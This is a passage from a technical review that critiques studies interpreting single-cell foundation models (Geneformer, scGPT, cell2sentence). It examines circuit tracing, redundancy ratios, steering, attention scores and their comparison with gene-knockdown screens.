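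Another edge leads from cytokinesis, the final splitting of the cell, in layer 11 to the spindle checkpoint in layer 15, although the checkpoint acts before the cell splits. Kendiukhov interprets this edge as feedback. If edges that match the biological order count as correct and edges that reverse it count as feedback, no edge could contradict the claim that layers follow biological time.

Kendiukhov also computes the average layer in which each process appears. Signalling comes first, with the MAPK cascade at 0.1, and regulation of gene expression comes last. But layer 0 contains only sources, because every target lies in a later layer. An average of 0.1 therefore means that MAPK entered the graph almost entirely through features that Kendiukhov had chosen to ablate in layer 0, so the ordering depends heavily on that choice.

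### Shared annotations

In about 53 per cent of edges between annotated features, the two features share at least one term. Kendiukhov considers this far above chance because the databases contain thousands of terms.

However, features can have many terms each, and Kendiukhov chose the sources for having the richest annotations. One source feature shares 142 terms with a single target, so it must have at least that many. An annotated Geneformer feature has about 8 terms on average. If a source has 150 terms out of an invented total of 2,000, then a target with 8 random terms shares at least one with probability

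$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{150}{2000}\right)^8 \approx 0.46.$$

Selecting well-annotated features roughly doubled the share of edges with a common term, so random edges could come close to 53 per cent.

The shares for the two models, 52.9 per cent for Geneformer and 53.0 per cent for scGPT, probably match by coincidence. In the closest comparison, which uses the same kind of cells and autoencoders trained on several tissues, the shares are 68.5 per cent for Geneformer and 53.0 per cent for scGPT. Switching to multi-tissue autoencoders raises Geneformer's share to 68.8 per cent on the same K562 cells. The share is almost the same on Tabula Sapiens cells, at 68.5 per cent, although there are fewer edges and they are less consistent. Kendiukhov concludes that the share depends on the autoencoder and not on the cells. This seems right, although the multi-tissue graphs also cover fewer layers.

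A suitable null would compare each edge with a pair of features that has the same source but no edge. The pair's target would be in the same layer as the edge's target, with the same number of annotation terms and the same coactivity with the source. Kendiukhov shuffled annotations among the features of a layer, which doesn't control for coactivity, and features that are active at the same genes will share terms whether or not ablating one changes the other.

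### Agreement between Geneformer and scGPT

Kendiukhov labelled features in Geneformer and scGPT with biological processes and looked for ordered pairs of processes, such as Golgi organisation to protein insertion into membranes, linked by edges in both models. Geneformer had 13,698 linked pairs, scGPT had 3,511, and 1,142 occurred in both. Randomly permuting the labels gave an average of 107.3 shared pairs, so the observed number is 10.6 times that expected by chance.

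A random permutation may be too weak a null because a few sources have edges to a large part of the graph. Both models have a Golgi organisation feature among their hubs, with 8,028 targets in Geneformer and 3,133 in scGPT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these targets cover 400 of the 1,126 processes in Geneformer and 200 in scGPT. If the targets were random, the models would still share about 400 × 200 / 1,126 = 71 pairs starting from the Golgi. Five of the 20 leading shared pairs start there. A better null would keep the number of edges into and out of each process in each model and shuffle only which processes are connected.

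The same problem affects the finding that disease-related pairs are 3.59 times as likely to occur in both models. Disease-related processes have a median of 14 edges, compared with 3 for the rest, so they have more chances to match. The category is also broad, covering 1,073 of the 1,126 processes.

Both models learned to fill gaps in similar data, so they could agree for a good reason and still be wrong about cells. Kendiukhov also proposes 29,864 edges as candidate discoveries because they connect processes that aren't known to be linked. The paper counts two processes as linked if they share at least three genes. But its leading "novel" pairs share 20, 43 and 22 genes, so by that definition their links were already known.

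### Tracing every feature in a layer

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) removed the bias towards well-annotated sources by ablating all 4,065 sufficiently active features in Geneformer's layer 5. To save time, it used 20 cells instead of 200 and measured effects only in layers 6, 11 and 17. It found 1,393,850 edges.

The paper describes the exhaustive graph as a 27-fold expansion over the 52,116 edges traced earlier from 30 features, but that total came from 120 features in four layers. The 30 features in layer 5 had 41,684 edges, spread over 12 later layers. Each source feature averaged 116 edges per target layer in the earlier tracing and 114 in the exhaustive one, so the new graph is larger because it covers more source features.

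Using only 20 cells makes individual edges less certain. With so few cells, a $d$ of 0.5 is only 2.2 standard errors from zero. A target with normally distributed changes and a true average change of zero would pass that threshold nearly 4 per cent of the time, though the rule about signs would remove some of these cases. The map contains 2.5 per cent of the roughly 56 million pairs tested, so chance may account for a fair number of its edges. But each source had 171 edges into layer 6 and 63 into layer 17, close to the 191 and 62 in the earlier work, which used 200 cells and should have few chance edges. The overall density is therefore more trustworthy than any particular edge.

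Eight of the 20 features with the most edges have no annotation. Kendiukhov presents this as evidence that earlier tracing systematically missed central features. But 46 per cent of all the features traced lack an annotation, so about nine in 20 chosen at random would lack one too. Annotation seems to have little to do with how many edges a feature has. Selecting only annotated features leaves out nearly half the layer, but it doesn't disproportionately exclude the features with the most edges.

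The hubs also matter less than Kendiukhov suggests in describing them as bottlenecks through which information must flow. The 72 features with more than 1,000 edges make up 1.8 per cent of the sources and, judging from the published counts, have 6 to 7 per cent of the edges. The rest come from thousands of other features.

### Ablating several features together

Ablating one feature at a time can give misleading results when features interact. Suppose that either A or B is enough to keep a target active. Removing only one has no effect because the other remains, so the tracing produces no edge from either, although removing both would switch the target off. If instead A acts on the target only through B, removing either one switches the target off, and the tracing produces two edges at full strength. Adding their effects would count a single route twice.

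To measure such interactions, Kendiukhov ablated groups of three features, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11, in every combination. The effects on layer 17 give a redundancy ratio,

$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|},$$

which would be 1 if the effects simply added up. The ratio averaged 0.59 for the seven groups whose features came from one pathway. Earlier tests on pairs had given a median of 0.74. In 94 per cent of 5,000 cases, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate ones, and in only seven cases was it larger. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and that the redundancy deepens as more features are removed.

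These ratios may come from the way $d$ is defined. Suppose that there is no interaction, so the raw changes add up exactly. Let each ablation on its own change the target by $m$ on average, with standard deviation $s$, and let the changes vary independently across cells. Each ablation then has a $d$ of $m/s$. Removing $n$ features changes the target by $nm$, but the standard deviation grows only to $\sqrt{n}\,s$, so

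$$R = \frac{nm/(\sqrt{n}\,s)}{n\,m/s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

This gives 0.71 for two features and 0.58 for three, close to the 0.74 and 0.59 that Kendiukhov reports. A positive correlation between the changes would raise both figures somewhat. The calculation assumes that $d$ is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, as in the circuit tracing. If so, the ratios are about what one would expect without redundancy, and combined effects larger than the sum should be rare.

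This explanation also fits the result for the one group that combined features from different pathways, DNA damage and mitosis. Its ratio was 0.56, slightly below the average of 0.59 for the other groups. If features were redundant because they represent the same pathway, its ratio should have been higher than theirs.

The model may still be redundant. Comparing the raw changes, without dividing by the standard deviation, would test this directly. Even then, a combined effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects could mean that the three features lie along one route. This is especially plausible for Kendiukhov's groups because their features come from successive layers. Redundant copies of the same information would instead produce small separate effects and a large combined one.

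### Amplifying features

The same study also made features more active, which is known as *steering*. Kendiukhov selected 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones, then amplified each of them in immature cells:

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,z_f v_f,$$

with $\alpha$ equal to 2 or 5. The measure of success was whether the model's output became more similar to the expression pattern of mature cells and less similar to that of immature ones.

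The three features in layer 17 shifted the output towards maturity in every cell, while most of those in layers 0 and 11 shifted it away in most cells. The shifts were tiny, about 0.001 to 0.003 on a measure based on cosine similarity. Kendiukhov takes the results as causal evidence that a feature's layer determines which way it moves a cell's state.

Layer 17 is Geneformer's last layer, so amplifying a feature there adds the feature's direction almost directly to the output. Kendiukhov selected the features because they were active in mature cells, so a shift towards the genes of mature cells is unsurprising. The study also amplified only three features, and it did not amplify unrelated features in the same layer for comparison.

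The features from earlier layers were also more active in mature cells, but amplifying them mostly moved the output away from maturity. A feature's association with maturity therefore didn't predict its effect, even within the model.

### Circuits from transcoders

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits in a different model, cell2sentence, with a different method. Cell2sentence is a language model whose input is a cell written as text, with its genes listed in order of expression. Its training data included abstracts of biological papers and 57 million human and mouse cells.

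Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every token separately. A *transcoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the stream. This makes it possible to calculate the contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ directly:

$$z_i\,(v_i \cdot w_j),$$

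where $v_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes to the stream and $w_j$ is the direction that feature $j$ reads from it. The dot product is the same for every cell, and only the activity $z_i$ varies. A similar calculation follows contributions that pass between tokens through attention. The edges are direct effects, unlike Kendiukhov's, which combine all routes.

The transcoders were a rough substitute for the MLPs. Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders raised the model's validation loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the MLPs raised it to 12.67. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of a correct token with transcoders was about a ninth of its original value. A circuit made of transcoder features may therefore leave out much of what the model does.

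Hosokawa and colleagues inspected 20 random features from layer 12 and found that 7 corresponded to particular genes or gene families. Many of the others responded to fragments of gene names. One responded to a "2" at the end of a name, and another to the letters "NN" in TNNI3 and TNNC1. This is a drawback of representing cells as text, because genes with similar names don't always have similar functions.

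Their case study traced how the model classified one heart cell as an arterial endothelial cell, a type that lines blood vessels. Features that respond to the gene names VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1 contributed strongly, and all three genes are closely associated with endothelial cells. The researchers found the full circuit large and hard to interpret, and they didn't ablate any features to confirm it.

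The circuit plausibly shows which genes the model used to identify the cell. Its arrows run from the marker genes to the cell type, whereas in development a cell becomes endothelial and then expresses markers such as VWF. The model's inference can still be sound, just as a doctor can correctly infer a disease from its symptoms.

### What an edge establishes

Unlike attention weights or coactivity, ablation can distinguish causation from correlation *within* a model. If one feature drives two others in later layers, those two will be active together, but removing one won't change the other unless the model connects them. A traced edge from 200 cells is therefore good evidence that the model's later activity depends on the source feature, at least for the cells and autoencoders used.

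The dependence may be small or indirect, or it may only reflect a component that stays in the residual stream. It also does not establish the direction of causation in the cell. In the earlier example, the model had the same internal edge whether gene X affected gene Y or Y affected X.

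## Model-derived relations tested against gene knockdowns

A knockdown can show the direction of an effect in the cell, which neither a correlation nor a traced edge can. Kendiukhov compared attention scores, sparse-autoencoder features and circuit-tracing edges with the Replogle screen. None predicted the screen's results well. How much this counts against the models depends on whether each test could have detected regulation if the models contained it.

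### Attention scores and 280 knockdowns

For each knocked-down gene, Kendiukhov took the attention scores between that gene and 1,999 others in 2,000 unperturbed K562 cells. Another gene counted as a responder if its expression differed significantly between cells with the guide RNA for the knockdown and control cells, with a log fold change of more than 0.5. The AUROC for one knockdown is the chance that a randomly chosen responder has a higher attention score than a randomly chosen non-responder.

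The AUROC for layer 13 of Geneformer V2-316M averaged 0.704 over 280 knockdowns, compared with 0.703 for correlation in the same cells. Kendiukhov chose layer 13 beforehand because it agreed best with TRRUST in brain tissue, so 0.704 was not selected as the highest of 18 results. The standard deviation across knockdowns was 0.147, so the standard error of the average is about 0.01.

The average ranged from 0.47 to 0.74 across layers. Layer 15 reached 0.743, and its lead of 0.040 over correlation held up in a cross-validation that chose the layer on some knockdowns and tested it on others (95 per cent interval 0.018 to 0.062), but it beat correlation on only 161 of the 280 knockdowns. The supplement also gives a K562 lead of 0.060 without naming a layer, and that figure matches neither layer 13 nor layer 15.

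Much simpler scores did better than either. Ranking genes by their variance across control cells, in the same order for every knockdown, gave an AUROC of 0.881. Ranking by mean expression gave about 0.84, and by the share of cells with a zero count about 0.81. These figures come from a smaller set of 151 knockdowns, on which correlation scored 0.696, but the gap is far too wide for the smaller set to explain.

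### Why variance predicts responses so well

It may seem odd that a ranking with no information about the knocked-down gene can predict its effects. The linear sketch from the start of the report helps to explain it. There, the cell's steady state was $x = Mu$, with $M = (I-B)^{-1}$. If the outside pushes $u_j$ vary independently from cell to cell, each with variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_i) = \sigma^2 \sum_j M_{ij}^2 .$$

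Up to a scale factor, $M_{ij}$ is the total effect on gene $i$ of knocking down gene $j$. The variance of gene $i$ in undisturbed cells is therefore proportional to the sum of its squared responses to pushes on each gene. This variance contains causal information about how responsive the gene is, but not about which knockdowns it responds to.

The screen adds to this advantage because many of its knockdowns hit essential genes, and sick cells tend to change in similar ways whatever the cause. Detection limits add to it too, because a gene with only a handful of RNA copies is unlikely to pass a significance test.

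An invented example shows how high such a ranking can score. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 genes each respond to 45 per cent of knockdowns, and the other 1,900 each respond to 0.6 per cent. A typical knockdown then has 45 + 11.4 = 56.4 responders, or 2.8 per cent of all genes, as in the K562 data. A score that only marks the 100 responsive genes covers 79.8 per cent of responders and 2.8 per cent of non-responders, so

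$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.798 - 0.028) = 0.885 .$$

This is close to what variance achieved. To improve on variance, an edge score would have to identify which of the 100 genes respond specifically to GATA1.

### What attention adds to gene-level features

To measure that addition, Kendiukhov used all 559,720 knockdown-gene pairs. A logistic regression trained on mean expression, variance and the share of zeros reached an AUROC of 0.895 on knockdowns left out of training. Adding the attention score changed the AUROC by −0.0004 (interval −0.001 to 0.000), and adding correlation changed it by −0.002.

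The edge scores still helped little when Kendiukhov tried decision trees as well as logistic regression, and held out target genes as well as knockdowns. The largest gain was 0.009 in the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends more on the top of the ranking. This was less than 4 per cent of the baseline.

Kendiukhov also compared each responder with up to five non-responders of similar mean, variance and share of zeros. On these matched genes, attention still had an AUROC of 0.609, but adding it to the gene-level features did not improve prediction. The matching must therefore have been imperfect, because if it had removed all gene-level differences, the 0.609 would have come from new information. There were probably too few non-responders with very high variance to serve as matches, and attention reflected the differences that remained.

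According to Kendiukhov, the number of pairs gives the test more than 99 per cent power to detect a gain of 0.005. That may be true, but perfect knowledge of transcriptional regulation might produce a smaller gain. Only 14 of the 280 knocked-down genes are transcription factors. For those 14, the gene-level features already score 0.913. An edge score that predicted every one of their responses perfectly would add 0.087 for each, which averages out at

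$$0.087 \times \frac{14}{280} \approx 0.004$$

over the whole set. An edge score limited to direct targets would add far less. If 5 of a factor's 56 or so responders were direct targets, moving those five to the top would add about 0.008 for that factor and 0.0004 overall, an amount the test could easily miss.

Kendiukhov also reports the 14 factors separately and finds the same pattern, with no gain from attention. This comparison is more relevant to gene regulation, but a gain of 0.008 would be hard to detect with only 14 knockdowns.

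The result is much stronger as evidence about total effects. Any knockdown can have such effects, whether or not the gene makes a transcription factor, and perfect knowledge of them would have raised the score from 0.895 to 1. Attention scores produced less than 1 per cent of that gain. So Geneformer's attention scores, combined with the gene-level features in this way, add almost no information about which genes respond to which knockdown in K562 cells.

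### RPE1 and the other screens

| Screen | Knockdowns | Attention | Correlation | Gene-level features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K562, CRISPRi | 280 | 0.704 | 0.703 | 0.895 |
| RPE1, CRISPRi | 1,251 | 0.748 | 0.658 | 0.942 |
| K562, described as CRISPR activation | 77 | 0.55 | 0.65 | not reported |

In the retinal line RPE1, attention scored clearly higher than correlation. The table gives layer 15, but layer 6 scored higher, at 0.776. However, variance alone scored 0.866, and adding attention to the three gene-level features raised their score by only 0.0001. Kendiukhov concludes that attention is a better stand-in for gene-level properties than correlation is, and the figures support this.

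The choice of genes also matters here. For RPE1, Kendiukhov added the knocked-down genes to the analysis even when they varied little, which raised the total from 2,000 genes to 3,309. The supplement gives separate results for the 418 knocked-down genes that were variable enough to qualify anyway. For these, correlation scored slightly higher than attention when all 3,309 genes were ranked (0.723 against 0.699), but attention scored higher when only the 2,000 were ranked (0.762 against 0.593). Attention's overall lead with the full set must therefore come mostly from knockdowns of genes that vary little. This makes sense because a gene detected in few cells has noisy correlations with everything, while its attention scores also draw on what the model learned from millions of other cells.

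One RPE1 result may conflict with the claim that edge scores contain no pairwise information. When Kendiukhov removed the part of the scores that expression statistics could explain, attention's AUROC fell from 0.722 to 0.527, but correlation's rose from 0.656 to 0.692. If these AUROCs measure how well edge scores predict knockdown responses, as their starting values suggest, then correlation contains some pairwise signal that the logistic regression failed to use. However, the methods section describes AUROCs for residual scores as measuring agreement with TRRUST, so it is unclear which of the two these AUROCs measure.

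The third screen reverses the order, with correlation ahead on at least 55 of 77 genes. Kendiukhov labels it CRISPR activation (CRISPRa), which raises a gene's activity instead of lowering it, and takes the reversal as a sign that results depend on the type of intervention. But the cited data come from Adamson and colleagues (2016), whose K562 screen appears to have used CRISPRi. If so, the reversal shows that the better score can differ between two knockdown screens of the same cell line.

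Two further datasets, from primary T cells and from neurons grown from stem cells, had seven usable knockdowns each. That is too few to tell whether attention and correlation perform differently. This matters because these cells are closer than K562 to the ordinary tissue that Geneformer trained on.

### Switching off attention heads

Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well each recovers TRRUST pairs, then switched off the top-ranked heads and recomputed the knockdown score. If those heads contained the model's information about regulation, and the score depended on that information, the score should have fallen.

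| Parts switched off | AUROC | Could this change attention in layer 13? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | |
| 50 heads that best match TRRUST | 0.701 | only through heads in layers 0 to 13 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 | yes, through most of them |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.704 | no |
| MLP in layer 15 | 0.704 | no |
| MLPs in layers 13 to 15 | 0.704 | no |
| MLP in layer 8 | 0.699 | yes |

Kendiukhov infers from these results that the heads labelled regulatory matter less than random ones and that the relevant computation is spread redundantly through the network. This inference depends on which layer supplies the attention scores. The baseline of 0.704 is the score of layer 13, and the other rows also suggest that the scores come from that layer. Switching off the MLP in layer 8 changed the result, so the scores must come from a later layer, but switching off the MLPs in layers 13 to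 15 changed nothing, so the scores can't come from any layer after 13.

Geneformer computes its layers in order, and within each layer attention comes before the MLP. Changes to layer 14, layer 15 or the MLP in layer 13 therefore cannot affect the attention weights in layer 13. The exact 0.704 in those three rows follows from this design, whatever the model had learned. Kendiukhov's registry of tests lists an effect of 0.0000 and no p-value for layer 14, as one would expect if all 280 scores were identical to the originals.

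A second ranking multiplies each head's agreement with TRRUST by its layer's knockdown score. The same registry has identical entries for the top 5 and top 10 heads under this ranking. The ranking favours late layers, so its top heads are probably all after layer 13.

Kendiukhov checked that the interventions changed the model. Intervening on heads that match TRRUST changed the model's final output scores 23 times as much as intervening on random heads. But those scores come after layer 17. An intervention in layer 15 can change them greatly without affecting layer 13, so the check doesn't show that the knockdown test could have detected the intervention.

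The comparison between the 50 chosen heads and the 20 random ones has the same weakness in a milder form. About 15 or 16 of the 20 random heads lie in layers 0 to 13. Heads that match TRRUST are more common in late layers, where many heads can't affect the score. A fair comparison would draw the random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones.

The result for random heads also depends on which heads are drawn. In an earlier round with three random sets, the score fell by 0.0007, 0.0004 and 0.0028, and only the last fall was significant. For the 50 chosen heads, the score fell by 0.0021, with a rough interval of −0.001 to 0.005 calculated from the published effect size. That interval includes the effect of removing the MLP in layer 8, which Kendiukhov treats as a real disruption.

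Even a well-designed ablation would only measure whether a head helps layer 13's attention rank the genes that respond to a knockdown. That ranking adds no information beyond the genes' variance, so a head that contributes to it might only help the model track which genes vary. Testing whether the model uses a head to represent regulation would require measuring a prediction that depends on regulation.

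Both the feature atlas and the circuit-tracing paper contrast the null result with the clear effects of ablating single features, even though the interventions behind the null result could not have changed the score. The circuit-tracing paper concludes that features, not heads or layers, are the natural unit of computation in these models.

### Features in knocked-down cells

To test the features, Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on 20 cells from each of 100 knockdowns, 48 of transcription factors listed in TRRUST and 52 of other genes. A feature in layer 11 counted as responding if its activity differed significantly from its activity at 100,000 positions in control cells, with an effect above 0.5. For each transcription factor, Kendiukhov then checked whether the responding features' top genes included more of the factor's listed targets than expected by chance.

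At least one feature responded in 92 of the 100 knockdowns, but only 3 of the 48 factors passed the check on targets. Kendiukhov repeated the test with autoencoders trained on several tissues as well as K562 cells, in case the original training data covered too few cell types. The intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

| Test | Autoencoder and layer | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
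| Any feature responds | K562, layer 11 | 92 of 100 | 85–96% |
| Responding features match the factor's targets | K562, layer 11 | 3 of 48 | 2–17% |
| | multi-tissue, layer 0 | 0 of 48 | 0–7% |
| | multi-tissue, layer 5 | 4 of 48 | 3–20% |
| | multi-tissue, layer 11 | 5 of 48 | 5–22% |
| | multi-tissue, layer 17 | 1 of 48 | 0–11% |

The five intervals for matching a factor's targets all lie well below the 30 per cent that Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success. They are too wide to rank the autoencoders or the layers confidently. Even the difference between 0 and 5 is borderline (p = 0.056 by Fisher's exact test).

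The two autoencoders for layer 11 also have no passing factors in common, although the model and the knockdowns were the same. MAX, PHB2 and SRF pass with the K562 autoencoder, while ATF5, BRCA1, GATA1, RBMX and NFRKB pass with the multi-tissue one. Some of these matches may therefore be due to chance. The methods section does not give the threshold for passing. At an uncorrected p of 0.05, chance alone would produce about 2.4 matches among 48 factors. With a strict correction, it would produce almost none, and three matches would be worth taking seriously.

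Passing was also difficult because an average of only 2.54 features responded to a knockdown, out of nearly 4,600 in the layer. For a factor to pass, one of those features had to group that factor's listed targets among its top 20 genes. Few features do this for any factor; in layer 11, Kendiukhov found just 112 significant matches between a feature and a factor's target list. If Geneformer represents the targets of GATA1 across 30 features that each change a little, this test would miss it.

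The test may have found few responding features because it averages over all gene positions in a cell. The autoencoder allows only 32 active features at each position, so a typical feature is active at fewer than 1 per cent of them. If a knockdown alters five target genes, it directly affects only five of about 2,000 positions. A comparison over all positions will barely detect that effect, though it can detect a broad shift in the state of the cell.

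It is also uncertain whether the 92 per cent reflects the knockdowns. Twenty cells contain about 40,000 positions, and the significance test treats these as separate observations, though positions in the same cell have much in common. Any 20 cells might differ from the controls in a few features because of, for example, their stage in the cell cycle or the quality of their RNA. Running the same test on 20 control cells with non-targeting guides would check this, but Kendiukhov reports no such comparison.

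Twenty cells is also a small sample for detecting changes in particular targets. Suppose a target averages one RNA copy per cell and the knockdown lowers this by 30 per cent. With 20 cells, the estimated fall of 0.3 copies would have a standard error of about 0.19 even if the counts varied only through random sampling, so the fall would often go undetected. The screen averages around 300 cells per knockdown, and using all of them would cut the standard error to about a quarter of that.

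A more basic problem is that Geneformer's input is measured after the knockdown has taken effect. If losing GATA1 lowers the expression of its targets, the input already reflects that drop, and a feature that merely groups those genes will respond. A match would therefore not prove that the model contains an edge from GATA1 to its targets. The test could also fail to find a match just because the listed targets didn't change much in those 20 cells.

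One could separate these possibilities by running the same check on the raw expression data, without the model, and counting how many of the 48 knockdowns significantly change the factor's listed targets. If that count were 30, Geneformer's 3 would count strongly against it, but if it were 4, Geneformer would be doing about as well as the data allow. Kendiukhov argues that the small gain from multi-tissue training shows that the model's representations are the bottleneck, but the gain only makes the choice of cells for the autoencoder a less likely cause. The knockdown data and the target list could still be responsible.

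### Traced edges and the direction of responses

To test the edges from circuit tracing, Kendiukhov paired the leading genes of each source feature with those of each target feature. This produced 2.58 million gene pairs, and Kendiukhov kept the 975,369 that had more than one supporting edge or a very consistent effect. The screen had knocked down 599 of the source genes, so 282,250 of the predictions could be compared with measured responses.

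A negative edge predicts that the target gene's expression falls after the knockdown. The predicted sign matched the sign of the response for 56.4 per cent of the pairs, and for 57.3 per cent of those supported by both Geneformer and scGPT. Kendiukhov takes chance to be 50 per cent and describes the predictions as marginally better than that.

Chance is 50 per cent only if predictions or responses are evenly split between rises and falls. Let $a$ be the share of predictions that are negative and $b$ the share of responses that are. If the two are unrelated, their signs agree with probability

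$$ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

With 80 per cent of predictions and 60 per cent of responses negative, their signs would match by chance in 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 of cases, almost exactly the observed figure.

The predictions are lopsided. Weighted by the published edge counts, about 76 per cent of the traced edges are negative. Kendiukhov doesn't report the share of negative predictions among the gene pairs tested, or the share of negative responses.

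| Share of responses that are negative | Chance agreement if 76% of predictions are negative | Chance agreement if 80% are negative |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 56% |
| 70% | 60% | 62% |

With 76 per cent of predictions negative, chance would give 56.4 per cent if about 62 per cent of responses were negative. That share is plausible for a screen of essential genes, since sick cells may well turn down the growth and housekeeping genes that dominate the best-annotated features. If most responses were positive, chance would be below 50 per cent and the edges would be more predictive than they seem. Shuffling the targets of each source gene would give the correct baseline without assuming either share.

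Edge strength was no better a guide, with a rank correlation of 0.038 with the size of the response. With so many pairs, this correlation is highly statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁹²), but it corresponds to about 0.1 per cent of the variance in ranks. The p-value is also too small, because it treats the 282,250 pairs as independent, although they share 599 knockdowns and far fewer features. Edge strength is measured by $d$, which ignores size, so there was little reason to expect it to predict the size of a change in expression.

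For each of the 599 genes, Kendiukhov also tested whether the genes that responded to its knockdown were over-represented among its predicted targets. They were for 36 genes, at an uncorrected p below 0.05. Chance alone would give about 30, with a standard deviation of 5, so the excess could easily be due to chance. The interval for the true rate of genes passing the test is 4.4 to 8.2 per cent, which allows for a few real successes but not many.

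The interventions also differ, because a guide lowers the expression of one gene, whereas ablating a feature alters every position where it is active, which may include dozens of genes. Pairing the leading genes afterwards assigns the whole effect to each of them. If GATA1 is one of a feature's leading genes and the others only accompany it, the procedure predicts the same targets for all of them, and the wrong predictions for the other genes would outnumber the correct ones for GATA1. Poor agreement could therefore come from this step as easily as from the model.

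A smaller test compared interventions on scGPT more directly with gene knockdowns, using four datasets. The supplement reports a rank correlation of 0.27 for one dataset in which cells had 13 days to respond, and 0.20 after adjustment for confounders. The corresponding correlation at 7 days was 0.11 and not significant. For T cells, the correlation was −0.33 before adjustment and 0.00 afterwards. Only the adjusted 13-day result remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and only barely (corrected p = 0.042). This is weak positive evidence, and nobody seems to have followed it up.

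### The missing positive control

Kendiukhov concludes from all these comparisons that the models encode coexpression and not causal regulation, and cites the 56.4 per cent agreement in the tracing paper as confirmation. But none of the comparisons measures coexpression in a way that could confirm the first half of that claim. The obvious check would be to predict the sign of each of the 282,250 responses from the correlation between the two genes. If correlation did as well as the traced edges and made the same mistakes, the edges would look like coexpression. Without that check, the result shows only that the edges predict poorly.

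The attention results don't establish that attention captures coexpression either. Attention and correlation performed equally well in K562 cells, but attention did better in RPE1 cells and worse in the smaller K562 screen, and the two scores agree only modestly. The incremental tests suggest that, for these responses, attention mostly reflects properties of single genes.

Kendiukhov acknowledges that the attention study has no decisive positive control, so the negative results could "reflect assay rather than model limitations". Kendiukhov argues that no genome-scale method for finding causal gene pairs exists to serve as one, and that other results show the pipeline is sensitive. It produces scores as high as 0.94, detects differences between cell lines, and finds signal for 7 of 18 transcription factors. Removing expression statistics also affects attention and correlation differently.

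These points rule out a pipeline that always returns 0.5. But the scores of 0.94 come from gene-level features, so they show that the pipeline is sensitive to those features, not that it is sensitive to gene pairs. The result for 7 factors measures agreement with TRRUST and uses no knockdown data. None of the four points shows that adding a real regulatory edge to variance and mean expression would raise the score.

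A control could also cover only the 14 transcription factors among the 280 knockdowns, rather than the whole genome. One could add their known targets, from TRRUST or binding data, to the gene-level features and see whether the AUROC rises. If it doesn't, the test can't detect regulation, and attention's failure on it doesn't show whether attention captures regulation. Gaps in TRRUST would reduce the gain but wouldn't necessarily remove it.

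The same data allow an even better control for total effects. One could measure each knockdown's effects in half of its cells, then use those effects as edge scores to predict responses in the other half. The resulting gain would be close to the highest that any edge score could achieve. For genes knocked down in both RPE1 and K562, the responses in RPE1 could also serve as edge scores for K562. That control would be more demanding, since it would show how far even real causal effects carry over between cell types.

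The difference between direct and total effects matters more for some of the three tests than for others. The attention test and the traced edges both use all the responses to a knockdown, so predicting an indirect effect counts as a success. A model that had learned only direct regulation would score badly on them, because most of the 56 or so genes that respond to a typical knockdown are probably indirect targets. The feature test uses listed targets, most of which should be direct, but the list is short and uneven. The screen also measures cells that have settled into a new steady state, as Kendiukhov notes, so later effects may obscure the immediate response to the knockdown. Measuring RNA within hours of a rapid knockdown would bring the laboratory result closer to the direct graph and make a mismatch much harder to attribute to indirect effects.

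## Predicting the results of new experiments

Researchers can also test a model as a whole. They pick a gene whose knockdown was not in the training data, have the model predict how every other gene will respond, and compare the prediction with the screen's results. The result of this test doesn't depend on which heads or features they chose to study.

A model that contained the right domain graph and used it to make predictions would predict different responses to the loss of GATA1 and the loss of a ribosomal gene, and the differences would be roughly right. Poor predictions are therefore evidence that the model doesn't use such a graph, though it could still contain one in a form that doesn't affect its predictions. Good predictions are weaker evidence that it does use one, because methods without any graph can also make them. The simplest such method predicts the same average response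 for every knockdown.

### How well the average response can score

Write the response to knockdown $p$, a list of changes across genes, as $\Delta_p = m + s_p$, where $m$ is common to all knockdowns and $s_p$ is specific to one. Suppose that the specific parts have equal variance and are unrelated to $m$ and to one another. Then the responses to two different knockdowns correlate at

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m) + \mathrm{Var}(s)},$$

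and $m$ on its own correlates with each response at $\sqrt{r}$.

In *Expression forecasting benchmarks*, Eric Kernfeld (writing as ekernf01), who develops benchmarks for such forecasts, quotes median correlations between responses, $r$, of 0.662 in the Adamson screen, which targeted genes with related functions, and 0.273 in a screen by Norman and colleagues. Under the assumptions above, predicting the average response would score about 0.81 on the first screen and 0.52 on the second, without using the name of the perturbed gene.

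In the earlier linear sketch, predicting the average fills every column of $(I-B)^{-1}$ with the same numbers, so the prediction contains no information about which gene affects which. High scores are even easier to get when the scoring compares expression levels instead of changes. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, a 2026 review, points out that these scores can be high just because many genes are stable across conditions.

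### Foundation models against simple baselines

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, Geneformer, scBERT and UCE) and two other deep-learning models (GEARS and CPA) with baselines of this kind. One test used the Norman data, in which CRISPR activation raised the expression of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in K562 cells. They fine-tuned the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs, repeating this for five random splits. The baseline predicted the effect of each pair by adding the changes measured for its two genes singly. Every model had a substantially larger error than this baseline over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes.

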